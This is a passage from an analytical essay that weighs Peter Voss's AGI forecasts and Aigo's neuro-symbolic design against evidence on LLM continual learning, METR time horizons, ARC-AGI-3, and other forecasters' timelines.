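Voss's early forecasts were bold even among people who wanted to build AGI. In the introduction to their 2007 book, Goertzel and Pennachin gave five to ten years as the most optimistic serious estimate. Voss's ten-year ceiling fell within that estimate, and the low end of his company's projection of three to six years was shorter. At the 2007 summit, Bailey reported that Ray Kurzweil expected AI before 2030 and described Voss as "even more bullish".

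He was also well outside the usual pattern. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. The most common prediction was roughly 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The two groups' predictions looked almost identical, and both resembled the 15 that had already failed. AI Impacts, a research group, likewise found that predictions made before and after 2000 had similar distributions.

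Voss doesn't fit one popular explanation for the preference, which is that a date about 20 years off makes a researcher's work seem relevant with little risk of the date being proved wrong during the researcher's career. In 2005 and 2007 he chose dates that would arrive during his own career, and he deserves some credit for making claims that could fail. But that doesn't make the dates better estimates, and the study gives no reason to think that his expertise would have helped him choose them.

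By 2024 Voss's prediction was less unusual. Futurism's *Matter of Time* quotes Goertzel as finding it plausible that human-level AGI would come in "three to eight years", a range that includes Voss's five. It also reports that Shane Legg had repeated his prediction, by then more than a decade old, of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Legg had kept the same date, while two of Voss's deadlines had passed since 2014.

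Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between two kinds of work, which affects how far to trust the new dates. "Grind" is spending a lot of labor and money on a problem that people already know how to solve, while "insight" requires an idea that nobody has had yet. People predict grind fairly well but have little basis for predicting insight, so a forecast based on grind is only as good as the case that no insight is missing.

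Voss made that claim in 2005, when he said that nobody needed to invent any fundamental technology. He made it again twenty years later in *The Secret is Out*, where he writes that he sees no fundamental theoretical or technical issues and that the company is "definitely not at a research stage". Either he was right in 2005 and greatly underestimated the grind, or some insight was missing that he didn't know about, in which case he may be in the same position now. Armstrong and Sotala add that even for pure grind, project leaders tend to estimate well only when they aren't directly involved in the project, and Voss is the company's chief executive and chief scientist.

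## Voss's explanation for the delay, and the challenge from language models

Voss believes that people could have built AGI twenty years ago, and he doesn't accept that his early dates failed because it was harder to build than he had thought. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović's "short answer" for the delay is that no project has had both the right theory and enough money. On this view, the large laboratories have money but are working from the wrong theory, and Voss, who has had the right one, has lacked funding.

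They also blame incentives. Academics gain more from publishing than from building, and companies need impressive demos to raise their next round of funding. Both groups try to beat existing benchmarks, on which an early general system would do badly because it would know very little.

The argument is consistent but hard to test. Nobody can confirm a theory of intelligence until someone builds AGI with it, and until then a shortage of money can explain any failure. The claim that AGI was feasible twenty years ago also has little evidence to support it. Voss and Jovanović take ChatGPT's success as a sign that hardware may no longer be a major bottleneck, but ChatGPT runs on far more computing power than anyone could have bought for this purpose in 2005.

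### The Narrow AI Trap

Early on, while he was running his telephone business, Voss told Faggella that hand-coding human knowledge into a system is always the quicker and cheaper way to get good results, and that commercial pressure therefore makes AI narrow. He kept the research in a separate company for this reason.

The separation didn't last. Voss told Boom Room that his investors did not share his interest in AGI and sold the company. He then spent another five years on development with a new team, until its investors also wanted a product sooner than he did. Voss writes in his roadmap that a prototype produced several impressive demos around 2019. Soon afterwards, the company turned to call centers and added many hand-written language, logic and business rules.

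He describes this as stepping into the "Narrow AI Trap" with "eyes wide open". The trap is the temptation to get a quick result by putting people's intelligence into a program instead of enabling the program to find the solution itself. The approach worked commercially. 1-800-Flowers and its sister companies used to hire about 3,000 temporary workers around Valentine's Day, and Voss says his system automated 90% of their chat support. But his staff had to enter the business rules by hand, because the system couldn't read the manuals and learn the job.

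By Voss's figures, the commercial version has brought in more than $100 million in revenue from enterprise customers, though he doesn't say how much of it paid for research. Still, the funding he lacks is not large. If each of the 62 people in his current plan cost $200,000 a year, 18 to 24 months of work would cost about $19 million to $25 million. His *LLMs are not the Path to AGI* puts the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million.

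So a lack of money explains part of the delay, but probably not all of it. Voss twice had a team working mainly on the general system for about five years. A strong general learner should then have been able to learn call-center work, which is the example he now uses to explain what AGI must do. He told Faggella that narrow applications are more effective until a system gets close to human level. That may be right, but it means the work, under his theory, brings little commercial benefit until it is nearly finished, and investors have to take the theory on trust.

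Some results would count against the theory regardless of the company's funding. Voss expects the system to learn increasingly by itself as it matures, so each new stage should require less human teaching than the one before. If the amount of teaching stays level or rises, the staff are supplying the intelligence through their lessons, and the project has fallen back into the trap. A team of twelve could record and publish its teaching hours now. Failure to learn a subject that outsiders had chosen, and for which the staff had not prepared lessons, would also count against the theory. And if the company got its 50 extra people and still missed its target by years, it would be hard to keep blaming a lack of money.

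### What Aigo has built

The company calls its current design the Integrated Neuro-Symbolic Architecture, or INSA. "Neuro" refers to fuzzy pattern matching, which handles noise well, and "symbolic" to explicit reasoning with words and logic. Voss compares these to fast and slow thinking, a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular. In INSA, both use a single graph that holds all of the system's knowledge and skills, rather than being separate modules. Every input can change that graph immediately.

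In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović explain how such a graph could build up concepts. The system reduces each thing it perceives to a vector, a list of feature values. It stores a particular dog, Rover, as one vector, groups Rover with similar animals under "dog", and groups dogs under "animal". A vector can have as many features as its concept needs. The system consults the graph constantly, so lookup speed matters. In the company's own comparison, a million lookups took its graph about 0.45 seconds and the commercial database Neo4j about 747 seconds.

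Much of this comes from the early design, including the single network, the feature lists, the fuzzy matching, the use of activation as short-term memory and the avoidance of backpropagation. But Voss has changed his views, or at least his emphasis, on some points. He and Legg once criticized Novamente for its logical representations, but his current architecture is named partly for symbolic reasoning. He also used to put animal-level cognition before language, but the training now starts at roughly the level of a three-year-old, who can already talk.

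For the new project, the company took its commercial engine, removed the hand-written rules and restored vision and other senses. About half the staff are what Voss calls "AI psychologists", who write lessons and tests for the system. He claims the system has reached roughly the language and reasoning ability of a three- to four-year-old, with less than ten person-years of work and no spending on cloud training.

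This claim is hard to assess. Voss writes that the company checks each stage with its own benchmarks and with standard cognitive tests, but he gives no scores and names no outside evaluator. The comparison with a three-year-old also depends heavily on which tests the company used, because a language test would miss much of what a child that age knows about objects and people.

Voss also told Boom Room that his team constantly retrains the system from scratch, which takes between a few minutes and a couple of hours, and then runs more than 20,000 lines of tests to check that it still behaves correctly. This is sensible while the algorithms keep changing, but it means the system hasn't had to accumulate knowledge over months, the ability Voss considers most important.

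### The 2023 test

The company has published one fairly detailed comparison with language models. At the end of August 2023, it gave 419 simple statements to Aigo, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, then asked each 737 questions. Some statements corrected earlier ones. For example, Tina wants a dog and a cat, but it turns out she only wants a cat. Aigo scored 88.89%, Claude 2 35.33% and GPT-4 less than 1%.

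GPT-4's score probably reflects how little text that version could handle at once. Its limit was 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, and the statements, questions and answers together would very likely exceed that. Claude 2 could handle 100,000 tokens, so its poor result is more informative.

The company tested its own product and marked the answers itself, by what it calls "a reasonable human standard". Neither 88.89% nor 35.33% corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 737, so the markers presumably gave partial credit or scored a different number of questions. Voss and Jovanović write in the same paper that an outside party should ideally design such benchmarks, because developers may otherwise test what their system can do instead of what it should be able to do.

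Even if the scores are accurate, they don't show that Aigo could learn a skill, because the test mostly measures storing and updating stated facts, which suits a graph of facts very well. The tested version also still had the hand-written rules that the company later removed, and both of its competitors are now more than three years old.

### Whether language models can keep learning

Voss bases his case against LLMs on three abilities he considers essential to human intelligence: learning incrementally, forming abstract concepts, and monitoring one's own thinking (metacognition). He gives learning the most weight.

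An LLM stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts the weights through backpropagation on huge batches of text, after which they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Voss told the Data Engineering Podcast that this makes an LLM "essentially a read only system". People, by contrast, fit each sentence they read into what they already know. He is right about ordinary practice, since providers update their models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026).

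Training the model on each new piece of information is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. The same weights support many abilities, so a change that improves one can damage others. Voss told Boom Room that he had co-written a review of more than 200 papers on attempts to solve this problem. He concludes that incremental learning is impossible for any system that relies on backpropagation or reinforcement learning.

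"Impossible" is too strong. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued training six small open models, with backpropagation, on web pages collected after the models' original training data ended. Five of the six improved on questions about recent news, and five improved on questions about older news. Each model's average accuracy on thirteen standard tests changed by at most one percentage point.

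The models still forgot some facts, which these averages do not show. On true-or-false questions about older events, the model that improved most went from wrong to right on 26% of the questions, but from right to wrong on 9.3%. The new data also helped preserve old knowledge, because 60 to 70% of the web addresses had appeared in earlier crawls and the models were partly reviewing old material. The researchers also used billions of tokens per model, which is far from learning one sentence at a time. Their results show that forgetting need not be catastrophic, but they do not show that an LLM can learn as Voss requires.

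Other methods come closer. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that change some of their weights during use, for example by learning to predict the text they are reading. It also reports that reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, because it favors solutions that stay close to the model's existing behavior. This complicates Voss's claim that reinforcement learning is part of the problem.

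Developers can also leave the model's weights unchanged and let the system write notes for later, or save programs that worked as reusable skills. Voss objects that this doesn't update the model itself, and that the model can't reliably find and use the information. Hou and colleagues partly agree. A summary may leave out the reason for an earlier decision, so that the system later reverses that decision, and stale notes gradually accumulate. They conclude that such tools do some of what continual learning does, but not all of it, and that AGI is still a considerable distance away.

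They also cite the opposing view that, with enough context and computing power, a combination of models, memory and retrieval will behave like a system that learns continually. That would be enough to meet Voss's own test, which is learning a new job as easily as a person does, and it shouldn't matter where the machine stores what it has learned.

### Concepts and self-monitoring

Voss and Jovanović make three complaints about the vectors LLMs use to represent concepts. They say the vectors reflect which words occur together in the training data instead of features of the real world, all have the same length, and don't change while people use the model. Voss adds that a child can recognize a giraffe after seeing one picture.

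The complaint about change is only half right. An LLM's stored vectors stay the same, but it computes a new representation of each word from the surrounding text, so it can work with a concept that a user has just explained. *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* relays a common argument that LLMs need many examples during training but learn quickly from the text in their prompt. If so, an LLM can form a new concept but loses it when the conversation ends unless something saves it, and much of the objection about concepts repeats the objection about learning.

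On metacognition, Voss argues that an LLM can't tell when it doesn't know something. He also points out that a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete eight steps correctly only 66% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the system never notices and fixes a mistake. Reflexion, a method in the survey by Hou and colleagues, has a model write down what went wrong and use those notes in its next attempt. That is at least a crude form of monitoring, though Hou and colleagues still regard the build-up of errors as the core difficulty in long tasks.

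### Learning a new job

The evaluation group METR measures how long a task AI models can handle. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers record how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success changes with that length. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were improving rapidly in the abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original time horizons had doubled every four months, and the update, which adds much longer tasks, found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. This is hard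 to reconcile with Voss's arithmetic. If a long task had a hundred steps and any mistake caused failure, a model would need to get each step right 99.3% of the time to succeed in half of its attempts. More likely, models make mistakes and repair many of them.

Language models do less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

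A time horizon doesn't measure learning on the job. A model can succeed with skills it already had from training, and it doesn't have to remember one task when it starts the next. An employee who did excellent work all day but needed the same instructions again every morning would fail Voss's test.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests learning more directly. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system must work out the rules and the goal by playing. A high score with the standard test setup is evidence against the idea that LLMs can't work out new rules from limited experience.

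A score needs more careful interpretation when people have adapted the setup for a particular model. If the setup guides the model toward a way of approaching the games, some of the intelligence is external, as Voss says of Deep Blue. If it only helps the model keep track of its earlier reasoning, it is more like a notebook that a new employee would be allowed to use.

The games don't test whether a system can still use those rules weeks later, alongside everything else it has learned. So a high score weakens Voss's objection on quick learning, but not on long-term retention. It's a pity that he reports no ARC-AGI-3 score for INSA. He complains that benchmarks reward stored knowledge, but this one depends on it much less than most, so a general learner that knew very little should still make some progress.

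### A similar date by a different route

Voss's current target is between mid-2027 and about the start of 2028, if he gets the money. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached similar dates by assuming that the current approach will keep working. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

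In April 2026, the group still considered METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence on when AI would automate coding (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, they preferred to extrapolate from how much AI was speeding up software engineers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace those engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

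The November forecast relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check this forecast properly, just as they can't check Voss's claim about a three- to four-year-old's abilities.

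The similar dates don't make either forecast more credible, because the reasons behind them conflict. Voss agrees with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that LLMs are an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI. If LLM-based systems reach AGI in 2027, Voss will have been roughly right about the date but wrong about the method. They might instead automate AI research without meeting his definition of AGI, and then discover a design that does. In that case he could be right that LLMs lack something essential, but they would still have helped lead to AGI.

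Automated researchers would also change Voss's own plans, since he says his main constraint is the size of his team. He told Boom Room that AI coding tools have so far raised his team's productivity by 10% at best, because the team is writing a kind of code that nobody has written before.
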